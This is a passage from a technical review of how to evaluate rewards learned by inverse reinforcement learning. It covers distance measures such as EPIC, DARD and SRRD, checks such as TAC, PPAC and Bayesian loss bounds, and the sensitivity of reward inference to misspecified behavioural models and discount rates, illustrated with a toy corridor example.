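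| True reward with a second, less important target | Fairly small | 1.26 |
| Random reward | About 1.41 | 1.38 |
| True reward × −1 | 2 | 1.71 |

The distances are in the right order, but an equivalent reward, which should be at 0, came out at 0.90. Skalse and colleagues suggest that this is because the estimate sums absolute values, so errors add up instead of cancelling.

Noise can also make a distance too small, as it did for the opposite reward. Once both canonical rewards have length 1, the L2 distance between them is √(2 − 2c), where c is the cosine of the angle between them. Independent noise moves c towards 0, which moves the distance towards √2 (about 1.41), whether the true distance is smaller or larger. For the shaped reward, c should be 1, but the estimated distance corresponds to 0.60. Noise with about two-thirds of the signal's variance would be enough to cause that difference.

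Errors in VAL's value function are a likely source. If the value network is wrong by e(s) in each state s, the canonical reward contains an extra term, γe(s') − e(s). This term is potential shaping, which the canonicalisation was supposed to remove. A more accurate value network will correct it, but sampling more transitions for the final average won't.

EPIC uses the same batch of sampled next states for every average, so potential shaping cancels exactly even in a small batch. In one simple task, Gleave and colleagues made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, with 95% intervals no wider than 0.023. But EPIC's result also depends on the rewards assigned to impossible moves.

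### Impossible and unsampled transitions

A learned reward can match the true reward on every move the agent can make and still get a poor EPIC score. Suppose the only error in the corridor's learned reward is that it gives 50 instead of 10 for jumping from cell 2 to cell 4. No agent can make that jump, but the error raises the average reward for leaving cell 2 from 3.5 to 13.5. EPIC subtracts this average from the reward for every step out of cell 2 and adds 0.9 times the average to the reward for every step into cell 2. The correlation between the canonical rewards over the four possible steps therefore falls from 1 to 0.45, which raises the EPIC distance from 0 to 0.52.

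DARD avoids most impossible transitions, but errors in its model of the environment can affect the result. In Wulfe and colleagues' Reacher experiment, the model's predictions were nearly perfect for most movements but differed from the true next states for some very fast ones. A bad reward can teach an agent to make such fast movements, as it did when Tien and colleagues' Reacher arm learned to spin.

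A different error arises when the tester has only an incomplete record of transitions and their rewards, and can't query the reward function for the missing ones. EPIC removes the shaping term −Φ(s) by subtracting the average reward for leaving s. If the record contains only a share v of the moves from s, but the formula still divides by the total number of moves, it removes only that share of the shaping term and leaves −(1 − v)Φ(s). If Φ(s) is 20 and a third of the moves are missing, about 6.7 units of shaping remain.

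Nyanhongo and colleagues simulated the effect of missing transitions with eight states, one action and a reward of 1 for every move. They added random potential shaping to this reward, which produced equivalent rewards, so a given transition should always have the same canonical value. Over 1,000 simulations, the standard deviation of EPIC's value for one transition was 0 with complete data, 2.84 with about a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with about 77% missing. DARD's values varied less, because it needs fewer transitions.

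Their own distance, SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance), takes its averages over moves that are likely to be in the record. Its canonical form is

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[ γR(s', A, S_1) − R(s, A, S_2) − γR(S_3, A, S_4) + γ²R(S_1, A, S_5) − γR(S_2, A, S_6) + γR(S_3, A, S_6) − γ²R(S_4, A, S_5) ]

S_1 and S_2 are states that follow s' and s, S_3 is any state where a recorded move starts, and S_4, S_5 and S_6 follow S_3, S_1 and S_2. The first three averages remove Φ(s) and Φ(s') but leave

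γ²Φ(S_1) − γΦ(S_2) + γΦ(S_3) − γ²Φ(S_4)

The other four averages are taken one step further ahead to cancel these leftover terms. Only the last two pair states that may have no move between them, and the record is still likely to contain some of those pairs.

To test SRRD, Nyanhongo and colleagues compared samples from a reward with samples from a heavily shaped version of it, so the correct distance was always 0. In a 20 × 20 gridworld and a bouncing-balls simulation, SRRD approached 0 with less data than DARD or EPIC. When the agent could move only to neighbouring cells, the samples covered less than 10% of all conceivable transitions, and EPIC did almost as badly as a correlation without canonicalisation.

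They also used the distances to identify which agent a reward function came from, by finding the most similar rewards whose agents were known. They tried four kinds of reward, three of them learned by IRL, in seven settings that included StarCraft II and hospital records. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 combinations and more accurate than DARD in 24. For hand-written rewards in StarCraft II, the accuracies were 76.5% for SRRD, 69.5% for DARD and 67.4% for EPIC. SRRD's advantage was usually smaller for rewards learned by IRL. This is only indirect evidence for SRRD as a test of recovery, because two rewards from the same agent can be similar and both be wrong.

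In theory, the upper limit on SRRD's relative shaping error is also half of DARD's and a third of EPIC's, provided the only missing transitions are those between states that the record doesn't directly connect. Some of that advantage comes from the definition of relative error, which divides the leftover shaping by the number of terms in the formula. SRRD's formula has eight terms, while the others have four.

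SRRD is designed to remove only potential shaping, not other kinds of error. When the researchers added random noise to the rewards, SRRD, DARD and EPIC all performed worse, and with enough noise they did no better than the plain correlation. SRRD and DARD also take more computation than EPIC. With 1,000 transitions to canonicalise and 1,000 sampled state-action pairs, EPIC needs about a million operations, while SRRD and DARD need up to a billion.

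### Variations to report

A tester can check most of these sensitivities without learning the reward again:

- Give the number of trajectories and a bootstrap interval. When comparing two learned rewards, give an interval for the difference between their scores.
- Use trajectories from a random policy, an expert, a mixture of the two and an agent trained on the learned reward. Report each score separately, because an average could hide a failure like Mirage.
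- Measure the distance from the true reward to a shaped copy of itself, to a random reward and to its own negative. In Reacher, these would show that 0.90 is as close to a perfect score as that estimate can be expected to get.
- Repeat the calculation with a second norm, and say whether either norm counts impossible transitions.
- Replace the learned reward's values for impossible transitions with other numbers. If the distance changes much, it partly measures values that can't affect behaviour in that environment.
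- State the discount rate and try others if the right one is uncertain. In the corridor, the EPIC distance between the true reward and the toll reward is 0 at γ = 0.9, but 0.15 if the tester canonicalises both at γ = 0.5.
- Learn the reward several times with different random seeds and report every run, including the bad ones.

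## Checks that do not need the true reward

Outside a benchmark, nobody has the true reward to compare the learned one with, so something else has to stand in for it. Each substitute depends on an assumption:

| Substitute for the true reward | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| A person's ranking of trajectories | The person knows what the observed agent wants |
| A ranking built from demonstrations | The demonstrator acts optimally for the true reward |
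| Answers to a few chosen questions | The true and learned rewards use the same known features |
| A reader who inspects the learned reward | The reader would recognise a wrong goal |
| A probability distribution over rewards | The behavioural model and the prior are right |

Rankings are most trustworthy when the demonstrator gives them. This is possible with human demonstrators, such as a driver who can say which of two routes she prefers, but not with animals such as mice.

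### Rankings by a person

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn such rankings into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC). A person says which trajectory in each pair is better. The tester then works out which one has the higher return under the candidate reward, and computes Kendall's tau-b:

TAC = (P − Q) / √( (P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y) )

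P is the number of pairs on which the person's ranking and the reward's ranking agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. The score ranges from −1 to 1.

People can also rank gambles. Suppose a reward gives 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that crashes 10% of the time and otherwise drives safely has an expected return of 4, which beats staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked. The reward ranks five of the six pairs of options as they do, so its TAC is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. If they had ranked only the three certain outcomes, its TAC would have been 1.

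Scaling a reward doesn't change its TAC. Muslimani and colleagues prove that potential shaping doesn't change it either, as long as the two items in each pair have the same distribution of starting states.

TAC gives every misranked pair the same weight, regardless of how much the mistake affects the agent's behavior. In the corridor, suppose a person ranks walking to the coffee above walking to the tea, and both above pacing. The reward that puts tea at −5 and the one that puts it at 9.5 each get one of the three pairs wrong, so both score 0.33, although only the second sends the agent to the wrong machine.

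Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for a small gridworld. The practitioners picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, and 93% of the time when they also saw each reward's TAC. The "expert" ranking used to compute TAC came from the task's own performance measure, so the study shows only that TAC helps when the ranking is right. The researchers warn that a ranking that doesn't reflect the person's real beliefs could mislead the designer. They also recommend ranking trajectories that differ qualitatively, because errors elsewhere can go unnoticed when the trajectories are similar.

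In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), one of the researchers compared 148 pairs of videos of a simulated lunar lander. Eleven practitioners then tried to set the eight weights of a reward to match the researcher's judgements. Agents trained on these rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts if the practitioner had seen TAC scores, and in 20% otherwise. The groups had only six and five members, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

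The follow-up also introduces Soft-TAC, a smooth version of the score that a neural network can be trained to maximise. A reward trained this way should score well on its own training comparisons, so a test needs new ones. Even a high score on new comparisons can mislead. Tien and colleagues' Reacher reward would have scored 0.93, yet the arm trained on it usually failed.

### Rankings built from demonstrations

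People rarely have time to rank many policies. In 2026, Wang, Ou and colleagues, in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, proposed building the ranking automatically. Their Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC) takes six steps:

1. Collect pairs of trajectories, a better and a worse one from the same starting state.
2. Learn the expert's action values, Q_E(s, a), from the better trajectories. An existing algorithm called SPOIL does this by alternating between two updates. One raises the values of the expert's actions relative to those of a current policy, and the other moves that policy towards high-value actions.
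3. Train a policy π_1 to copy the worse trajectories.
4. Improve it repeatedly, with π_{k+1}(a | s) proportional to π_k(a | s) exp(Q_E(s, a) / α). A larger α means smaller changes.
5. Rank the resulting policies by their returns under the candidate reward, separately for each starting state.
6. Compute Spearman's correlation between this ranking and the order in which the policies were built, and average over the starting states.

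In the corridor, let π_1 toss a coin in both cells, and let α = 5. The exact action values favour stepping right by 5 in cell 2 and by 1.9 in cell 3, so each update multiplies the odds of stepping right by e^1 = 2.72 and e^0.38 = 1.46. From cell 2, the policies have these expected returns:

| Policy | Steps right in cell 2 | Steps right in cell 3 | True return | With tea at −5 | With tea at 9.5 |
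|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π_1 | 50% | 50% | 5.33 | −0.31 | 8.78 |
| π_2 | 73% | 59% | 6.56 | 3.37 | 8.51 |
| π_3 | 88% | 68% | 7.61 | 6.22 | 8.46 |
| π_4 | 95% | 76% | 8.22 | 7.70 | 8.54 |

The reward with tea at 9.5 gets a PPAC of −0.4, so the test detects the error. The reward with tea at −5 gets a perfect 1, because all four policies lie between choosing by coin toss and choosing the coffee, and a reward that undervalues tea still ranks them correctly.

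Wang and colleagues tested PPAC on five rewards in each of two tasks, a gridworld with a key and a locked door, and HalfCheetah:

| Reward | TAC, both tasks | PPAC, gridworld | PPAC, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| True reward with potential shaping | 1 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for a second goal | 1 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for a second goal | 1 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
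| Constant (gridworld) or random (HalfCheetah) | −1 | −0.94 | −0.93 |

PPAC puts the rewards in the intended order, while TAC can't separate the top four. But the comparison puts TAC at a disadvantage because all the better trajectories came from a fully trained agent and all the worse ones from a half-trained agent, which is much less variety than Muslimani and colleagues recommend. The researchers constructed all five rewards themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how PPAC handles the errors that IRL makes.

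The bottom row is less reassuring than it looks. Reversing a reward's sign reverses its rankings, so a constant of the opposite sign would have scored 0.94. It would deserve that score in the gridworld, where an agent given a penalty per step learns to finish quickly. But the negative of the random HalfCheetah reward would have scored 0.93, even though it is no more informative than the original.

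In the corridor, an update can lower the true return even with exact action values, although Wang and colleagues state that every such update raises it from every state. Suppose π_1 tosses a coin in cell 2 but turns back from cell 3 99% of the time. Its true return from cell 2 is 3.41. The next three policies earn 2.81, 2.14 and 1.79, so the true reward would score −1 on these four policies. The return falls because the update values stepping right in cell 2 by what the expert would earn afterwards, but this policy mostly turns back before it reaches the coffee. The returns recover with further updates. The true reward's scores of 0.98 and 0.99 suggest that the problem was small in the two experiments, but a tester without the true reward couldn't tell whether it was small.

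Learning the action values is also harder than the method assumes. Wang and colleagues accept that demonstrations don't determine the reward, but say that they do determine the expert's action values. Yet anyone who knows an optimal expert's action values can calculate the average reward for each action:

E[ R(s, a, S') ] = Q_E(s, a) − γ E[ max over a' of Q_E(S', a') ]

So recovering the action values is at least as hard as recovering this average reward. Watching an optimal agent walk to the coffee shows only that turning left in cell 2 is worth at most 9. SPOIL may return action values that fit the expert's behavior but are still wrong.

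Finally, the test is partly circular because it assumes that the better trajectories come from an expert who is optimal for the true reward, and many IRL algorithms assume the same about the same data. If the assumption is false, the learned reward and the reference ranking can be wrong in the same way. For example, the agent that values coffee at 10 and tea at 6 turns left because it discounts at 0.5. If the worse trajectories mostly go straight to the coffee, a tester who assumes a discount rate of 0.9 will build a chain of policies that leads to the tea. The test then gives a score of 1 to a learned reward with tea at 9.5 and a score of −1 to the agent's real reward. Comparisons from someone other than the demonstrator would make the test more independent.

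Wang and colleagues describe PPAC as closer to a necessary condition than a sufficient one, because a high score covers only the behaviour in the data.

### Asking a few questions

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) look for the equivalent of a driving test, a short list of questions whose correct answers prove that a robot will act well. They define a robot as aligned with a person in a given environment if its policy is optimal under the person's reward from every state.

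They assume that the robot acts optimally for some reward of its own, and that both rewards are weighted sums of the same known features. For each state s, take an action a that is optimal under the person's reward and an action b that isn't. Let Φ(s, a) be the discounted feature counts from taking a and then following the person's optimal policy. The robot passes if its weights w satisfy

w · [ Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b) ] > 0

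for every such combination. Brown and colleagues prove that every policy that is optimal for the robot's reward is then also optimal for the person's.

In the corridor, with weights c for coffee and t for tea, cell 2 gives 0.9c − t > 0 and cell 3 gives c − 0.81c > 0. A reward therefore passes if coffee is worth more than 0 and tea is worth less than 0.9 times as much as coffee. The reward of zero everywhere fails because the inequalities are strict. The reward with tea at −5 passes. The guarantee covers what an agent will do in this corridor, so the tester would need a new test if the wall were added.

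The tester can calculate the weights without seeing them, using at most k reward values for k features. The tester can also use preferences between trajectories, because each one gives an inequality that the weights must satisfy. In a gridworld where a robot should reach a goal without entering the water, it was enough to ask whether the robot would rather finish than keep walking on land, and whether it would rather walk on land than enter the water.

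Asking the robot only for its next action can't prove alignment, because a policy with some randomness might act differently next time. Brown and colleagues tried three ways of choosing which states to ask about. The most accurate one asked about states along trajectories that are especially informative about the reward.

These problems with robots are smaller for IRL, because the tester has the learned reward on a computer and can calculate its answer to any question without assuming that a robot will answer consistently. Knowing the correct answers is harder, because designing the test requires the person's reward. When people can't write their reward down, Brown and colleagues build a test from people's comparisons of trajectories. In a driving simulator, where a program with a known reward answered for the person, the best tests classified every reward correctly, and one of them needed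 only six questions. In a small pilot study with human answers, accuracy fell to 72%.

The requirement of shared features is the most restrictive condition. If a cleaning robot's feature list leaves out broken vases, the test will have no questions about them. Brown and colleagues point out that features can be complex and that a neural network can supply them, but a learned reward may still depend on something the person never considered. For example, the reward learned in Tien and colleagues' feeding task depended on which side of the mouth the spoon was on.

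Brown and colleagues also prove that two environments are enough to determine, to within any chosen error, whether a robot is aligned in every environment with the same states and reward. The proof assumes that the tester knows the true reward, can build any environment and can see the robot's whole optimal policy in it. No real tester has that much freedom, but the result supports testing in environments designed for the purpose.

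### Reading the learned reward

A tester can also examine the learned reward function itself. Michaud and colleagues argue that this may become easier than examining a policy, because a goal such as "get to the airport" can stay simple while the route to it grows complicated.

The researchers inspected the learned reward in their coin-flip gridworld, where a goal block is in either of two corners, and found that it was right for the wrong reason. The learned reward takes one image from before a step and one from after it. The researchers computed a saliency map, which shows how strongly the output responds to a small change in each pixel. The output responded almost entirely to the second image, but computing the true reward requires the first image to locate a goal that the agent is covering.

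They guessed that the network was only checking whether a goal was visible in the second image, and tested this with images they made by hand:

| Change to the images | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the goal | 0 | About 1 |
| Add a second goal and put the agent on one of them | 1 | About 0 |
| Add many goals and put the agent on one of them | 1 | Negative |

The saliency map suggested the explanation, and the hand-made images confirmed it. Neither check shows whether an error in the learned reward will affect an agent's behaviour. In a world with two goals, the learned reward was about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less for every other step. These values are far from the true rewards of 1 and 0, but they still favour reaching a goal, so agents trained on them did well.

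In the Atari game Seaquest, the learned reward relied on the score display, where the digits change whenever the player earns points. Removing the display made the learned reward's output much noisier. Yet agents trained on the learned reward earned 41% as much as agents trained on the true reward with the display, and 58% as much without it. Michaud and colleagues call their methods conservative because they flag many changes that turn out not to matter. They also warn that finding no problem can give a false sense of security.

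Potential shaping makes a reward harder to read. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, therefore search for the potential Φ that makes the shaped reward as simple as possible. One of their measures of simplicity is the average absolute reward, which is low when most rewards are near zero. Another is how little the reward changes from one step to the next.

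Under the first measure, with the corridor's four moves counted equally, the true reward and the toll reward simplify to the same function. It gives 5.56 for entering the coffee cell, −0.84 for turning back from cell 3, and 0 for the other two moves, including the one that reaches the tea. This function ranks policies as the true reward does, because it lowers every return from cell 2 by 4. But the simplest equivalent reward isn't always the one the agent has, and a reader could easily conclude from this one that the agent doesn't care about tea.

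In 10 × 10 gridworlds, the method turned heavily shaped rewards back into something close to the simple originals. Rewards learned from comparisons or with AIRL still looked noisy afterwards. Jenner and Gleave take this as a sign that the learned rewards contain real errors, since the method could have removed shaping alone. The inference is reasonable if the true reward is simple, as it was in these gridworlds, but someone studying an unfamiliar agent may not know whether it is.

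Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, show people pairs of short trajectories with the average reward for each. Both trajectories in a pair start in the same state but then follow different actions. If the average reward is lower when a car swerves, a person can guess that the learned reward penalises swerving. A search program chooses the pairs, favouring large differences in reward between otherwise similar trajectories.

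They tried this on an AIRL reward for a gridworld in which an agent rescues people from a burning building, but they tested a neural network instead of human readers. After training on 800 pairs, the network predicted the rewards of new trajectories with a correlation of at most 0.60. The researchers suggest several reasons why the correlation was not higher, including too few examples and a learned reward that often gave different values in apparently similar situations. Predicting a reward's output is also a different skill from noticing that the reward is wrong.

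A reward written as a program is easier to check. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write reward functions in Python.

The model receives states from expert and random trajectories, proposes programs, and revises the ones that fail to give the expert's states higher values. In the coin-flip gridworld, a program with the same flaw would contain a line that returns 1 when no goal is visible, and a reader could spot that line without a saliency map.

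In BabyAI, a set of gridworld tasks, the programs learned to separate expert states from other states perfectly, using eight expert trajectories per task. Agents trained on the programs usually matched agents trained on the true reward. One exception was a task about opening a matching door, where they succeeded 35% of the time, against 79% with the true reward. The program for that task may still have encoded the right goal, because Sapora and colleagues found that a correct program can be hard to train on until the language model adds intermediate rewards. They also report that the method scales poorly to states described by many numbers or by raw pixels. Their experiments don't measure whether people who read the programs find the mistakes.

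### Putting a bound on the loss

Instead of choosing one reward, an observer can keep a probability distribution over all the rewards that might explain the demonstrations. Bayesian IRL computes this distribution, the posterior:

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) P(R)

P(R) is the prior, the observer's belief before seeing the demonstrations D. P(D | R) comes from the behavioural model, usually Boltzmann rationality.

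Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the posterior to estimate how much a policy could lose:

1. Draw many rewards from the posterior, all scaled to the same size.
2. For each one, subtract the policy's expected return from the best possible expected return.
3. Sort these losses and read off a high percentile.

To allow for sampling error, they read slightly further up the list. With 1,000 samples, a 95% confidence bound on the 95th percentile is the 961st-smallest loss, not the 950th. (The calculation treats the samples as independent. Samples from the usual algorithm resemble their neighbours, so the real uncertainty is larger.)

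Suppose coffee is worth 10 and the posterior over tea's value is uniform from −10 to 9. In the original corridor, walking to the coffee is optimal for all these rewards, so the bound on its loss is 0. With the wall in place, the 95th percentile of the loss is 8.05 for a policy that leaves the tea alone and 9.05 for one that fetches it. The user can tell from these large bounds, but not from a single learned reward, that the demonstrations contain too little information about tea's value.

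Brown and Niekum tested the method in 200 random gridworlds with optimal demonstrators. From nine demonstrations, the average bound on the 95th percentile was 0.13, while an older theoretical bound gave 47.5. Across the experiment, the method's bounds on the 95th percentile were at least as large as the true loss 98% of the time.

In a driving simulator, they ranked three policies from one demonstration of safe driving. The bounds were 0.85 for a safe policy that kept to the right lane, 1.09 for one that ignored other cars, and 2.44 for one that tried to hit them. A simpler worst-case bound, based on how often each policy collided and how often it used each lane, rated the safe policy worst because the demonstrator had changed lanes more often than that policy did.

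Computing the posterior this way means solving the environment again for every sampled reward, which is impractical for something like an Atari game. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) avoids this by using ranked demonstrations and the T-REX formula. The method trains one network, freezes everything except its last layer, and samples only that layer's weights. A laptop can then produce 100,000 samples in about five minutes. However, the posterior covers only rewards that the frozen features can express. If none of those features responds to broken vases, no sampled reward will depend on whether vases break, and the bound will look safe.

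Other researchers use the bounds to guide data collection. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) asks the demonstrator questions whose answers should reduce the bound, and *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the bound to judge whether a robot has seen enough demonstrations.

These checks all depend on the assumed behavioural model. Suppose tea is worth 4, and the agent takes the better action 80% of the time and tosses a coin otherwise, so it turns left towards the tea on 10% of its visits to cell 2. An observer knows that coffee is worth 10, records only the choices in cell 2, and assumes a Boltzmann agent with β = 50. An agent that reliable would turn left so often only if tea were almost as good as coffee, so the observer's best estimate for tea is 8.96. With more data, the posterior narrows around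 this value and the bound on the loss from always taking the tea falls to about 0.04, but the true loss is 5.

Brown and Niekum saw the same effect in their gridworlds with a demonstrator that acted randomly 20% of the time. With β = 50, the bound was often lower than the true loss. Values of β above 1 and up to 10 gave reliable bounds that were still tighter than the worst-case bound. They could tell which values worked because they had the true rewards. A tester who doesn't have the true reward needs other evidence of how reliable the demonstrator is.

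## Small errors in the observed behaviour or the assumed model

The observer who assumed β = 50 for a careless agent made a large mistake about the agent, and estimated the loss from always taking the tea at 0.04 when it was 5. Whether smaller mistakes always do proportionally less damage depends on which reward functions the observer considers. If they do, a tester can tolerate an imperfect behavioural model and a limited number of recordings.

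### When a wrong model does little harm

Let f be the behavioural model that the observer assumes, and g the process that really turns rewards into behaviour. Skalse and Abate call f ε-robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

1. If f(R_1) = g(R_2), the distance between R_1 and R_2 is at most ε.
2. If f(R_1) = f(R_2), the distance between R_1 and R_2 is at most ε.
3. f can produce every policy that g can produce.
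4. f and g are different.

The first condition is the most important. If an agent with reward R_2 behaves as g dictates and the observer explains that behaviour with R_1, the two rewards must be close. The second condition requires the same closeness when the observer's model is right. The third rules out data that would be impossible under the model, and the fourth only ensures that the model is actually misspecified. The distance between rewards is mostly measured with STARC, halved so that it runs from 0 for rewards with the same policy ordering to 1 for opposite orderings.

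For Boltzmann-rational and MCE models, the assumed model f is provably ε-robust to the real agent's behaviour g exactly when g(R) = f(t(R)) for some transformation t that moves no reward by more than ε. In other words, the real agent has to behave just like a model agent with a slightly different reward. Suppose a Boltzmann agent in the corridor can smell the tea, and so acts as if it were worth 4.4 instead of 4. The observer then infers 4.4, which is off by only 0.4.

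Almost any agent fits this description for some t. If a policy π takes every action with nonzero probability, then some reward has log π(a | s) / β as its optimal action values, and π is the Boltzmann policy for that reward. So observing such a policy in one environment cannot rule out the Boltzmann model, however badly the model describes the agent, and a perfect fit is no evidence that t is small. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) likewise notes that if an agent does not decide as an MCE model assumes, the reward that the model implies is still well defined but need not be the agent's own.

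Unless there is only one state and two actions, optimal policies don't determine the policy ordering. The optimality model therefore fails the second condition for any small enough ε, and for those ε it tolerates no g.

### Opposite rewards, almost the same behaviour

Take one state, two actions and a Boltzmann agent with β = 1. If the actions are worth 0.01 and −0.01, the agent picks the first with probability

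e^0.01 / (e^0.01 + e^−0.01) = 0.505

If they are worth −0.01 and 0.01, the probability is 0.495. The policies differ by one percentage point, but the rewards are exact opposites and have the largest possible STARC distance.

An observer would need about 40,000 choices to tell even the first agent from one that tosses a coin. The standard error of a frequency near one half is 0.5/√n after n choices, and it must fall to 0.0025 for 0.505 to lie two standard errors above 0.5. No amount of data would help if the agent also had a slight habit of pressing the right-hand button.

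Skalse and Abate formalise this. They call g a δ-perturbation of f if the policies f(R) and g(R) are within δ of each other for every reward R. This covers small biases in the agent and small errors in estimating its policy. They say that f is ε/δ-separating if any two rewards more than ε apart give policies more than δ apart. They prove that f is ε-robust to all δ-perturbations that satisfy the third condition above if and only if f is ε/δ-separating.

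For the proof, first suppose that f is separating, the agent's reward is R_2 and the observer infers R_1, so that f(R_1) = g(R_2). Since g(R_2) is within δ of f(R_2), so is f(R_1), and the two rewards must therefore be within ε of each other. Now suppose that f isn't separating. Then two rewards more than ε apart have policies within δ of each other. Let g swap those two policies and agree with f elsewhere. This g is a δ-perturbation, and under it the observer infers the wrong one of the two rewards.

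No continuous model is separating for any ε below 1 and any δ above 0. A model is continuous if a small enough change in the reward's numbers makes only a small change in the policy, as in the Boltzmann and MCE models. A very small reward and its negative have nearly equal numbers, so a continuous model gives them nearly equal policies, even though the two rewards are opposites.

Skalse and Abate show that requiring every reward to have the same L2 norm does not exclude these cases, because potential shaping can increase a tiny reward's norm to any size. Adding 10 to the reward for each action in the example gives (10.01, 9.99) and (9.99, 10.01). Both have a norm of about 14.1, and they produce the same policies as before.

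### A discount rate that is off by 0.01

The observer also has to assume a discount rate, and Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of people's discount rates vary a good deal. Suppose a reward contains shaping for γ = 0.99, and somebody evaluates it at γ = 0.98. The shaping term splits into two parts:

0.99Φ(s') − Φ(s) = [ 0.98Φ(s') − Φ(s) ] + 0.01Φ(s')

The bracketed term is harmless shaping at the new rate. The remaining term is a bonus of 0.01Φ(s') for entering s'. If Φ(s') is 1,000, the bonus is 10, as much as the reward for the coffee.

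The toll reward went wrong in the same way, with a potential of only −10 but a larger change in γ. If cell 3 of the corridor has a potential of 1,000, pacing is worth about 252 at γ = 0.98, while going for the coffee is worth only 19.8. If the potential is −1,000 instead, the agent takes the tea.

The theorem built on this covers every model whose predicted behaviour doesn't change when a shaping term for its own discount rate is added to the reward, which includes all three standard models. If the actual and assumed rates differ at all, and the agent's actions affect where it goes, the model isn't ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. Suppose the agent discounts at 0.99, while the observer assumes 0.98 and evaluates rewards at that rate. An agent whose whole reward is a shaping term for 0.99 is indifferent between all policies, and so is an agent with the negative of that reward. They behave identically,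 so the observer must give the same answer for both. At 0.98 the two rewards are opposites, a distance of 1 apart, so any answer is at least 0.5 from one of them.

These are strange agents. One of them gains 990 on entering a cell and pays 1,000 on leaving it. It would be reassuring if the trouble were confined to them, but it isn't. Go back to the ordinary corridor, with coffee at 10, tea at 4 and a Boltzmann agent with β = 1 that really does discount at 0.98. Its log-odds of stepping right are 9.8 − 4 = 5.8 in cell 2 and 10 × (1 − 0.98²) = 0.396 in cell 3. The observer knows that walking itself has zero reward, which rules out shaping altogether, and solves for the two drinks:

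| Assumed discount rate | Coffee | Tea | Tea as a share of coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 6.7 | 0.7 | 10% |
| 0.98 (correct) | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| 0.99 | 19.9 | 13.9 | 70% |
| 0.995 | 39.7 | 33.7 | 85% |

All four rows fit the behaviour perfectly. The real agent would rather have an even chance of coffee than a guaranteed tea, since 5 is more than 4, but according to the third row it would rather have the tea.

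This happens because the agent loses a fraction 1 − γ² of the coffee's value by turning back in cell 3, and this fraction halves as γ rises from 0.98 to 0.99. The same error of 0.01 matters much less for a less patient agent. If the agent discounts at 0.89 and the observer assumes 0.90, the estimates are 10.9 and 4.9.

### Transition probabilities, and the exception for temperature

Skalse and Abate prove a parallel result for the transition function, with S'-redistribution in place of shaping. If the observer is even slightly wrong about where a single action leads in a single state, no standard model is ε-robust for any ε below 0.5.

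This happens because, as in the slippery corridor, two rewards can have the same average for every action on one floor and different averages on another. Skalse and Abate give an example in which two rewards are equivalent on a slippery floor and exact opposites on a dry one.

The temperature parameter β and the MCE model's weight α are exceptions. Skalse and Abate report, from their earlier paper, that a wrong value for either affects only the scale of the inferred reward and leaves the policy ordering unchanged. Villin and colleagues use the same fact for rewards built from weighted features, provided that the rescaled weights stay within the size limit their method imposes.

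The exception no longer holds once something fixes the scale. In the original corridor, with γ = 0.9 and β = 1, suppose the observer already knows that coffee is worth 10, looks only at cell 2 and assumes β = 2. Then 2 × (9 − t) = 5, so the observer infers that tea is worth 6.5. The careless agent with β = 50 went so wrong for the same reason.

It also requires the agent to be equally reliable everywhere. Suppose β is 1 in cell 2, but the agent is less careful near the coffee, so β falls to 0.5 in cell 3. The log-odds in cell 3 then drop from 1.9 to 0.95. An observer who assumes β = 1 throughout infers rewards of 5 for coffee and −0.5 for tea, and concludes that the agent dislikes tea. People's attention varies much more than this over a day.

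### A more hopeful bound

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask the same question in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* and reach a more optimistic conclusion. They describe the reward by parameters θ, and the observer picks the θ̃ that makes the recorded actions most likely under the assumed model. They measure the reward error as the squared distance between θ̃ and the true θ*. They measure the model error as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the person's own choices, of the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the assumed one. It is zero when the model is exactly right.

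A small error in the assumed model of behaviour can cause a large error in the inferred reward. In one example, a person picks a number a between 0 and 1, and the reward is a^θ (1 − a)^(1−θ), which favours high numbers if θ is near 1 and low numbers if θ is near 0. The only recorded choice is 1, so the observer infers that θ is about 1. But the person's θ is actually near 0, and they are a billion times likelier to pick numbers in a tiny window around 1 than the model predicts. If the window is 10^−12 wide, the person lands in it less than once in a thousand choices, so the KL divergence between their behaviour and the model stays small, even though the inferred θ is wrong by almost its whole range.

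Hong and colleagues prove that a demonstrator of this kind exists for every environment with continuous actions and every finite data set. They don't expect to encounter one, because its quirk would have to affect exactly the actions in the data set.

Their main theorem excludes such quirks by assuming that the policies are strongly log-concave in θ. For every state and action, the graph of log π(a | s; θ) against θ must curve downwards everywhere, at least as sharply as a parabola with second derivative −c. Then

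average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

where the KL divergence compares the real and assumed policies at the true θ*, in the states the person visits.

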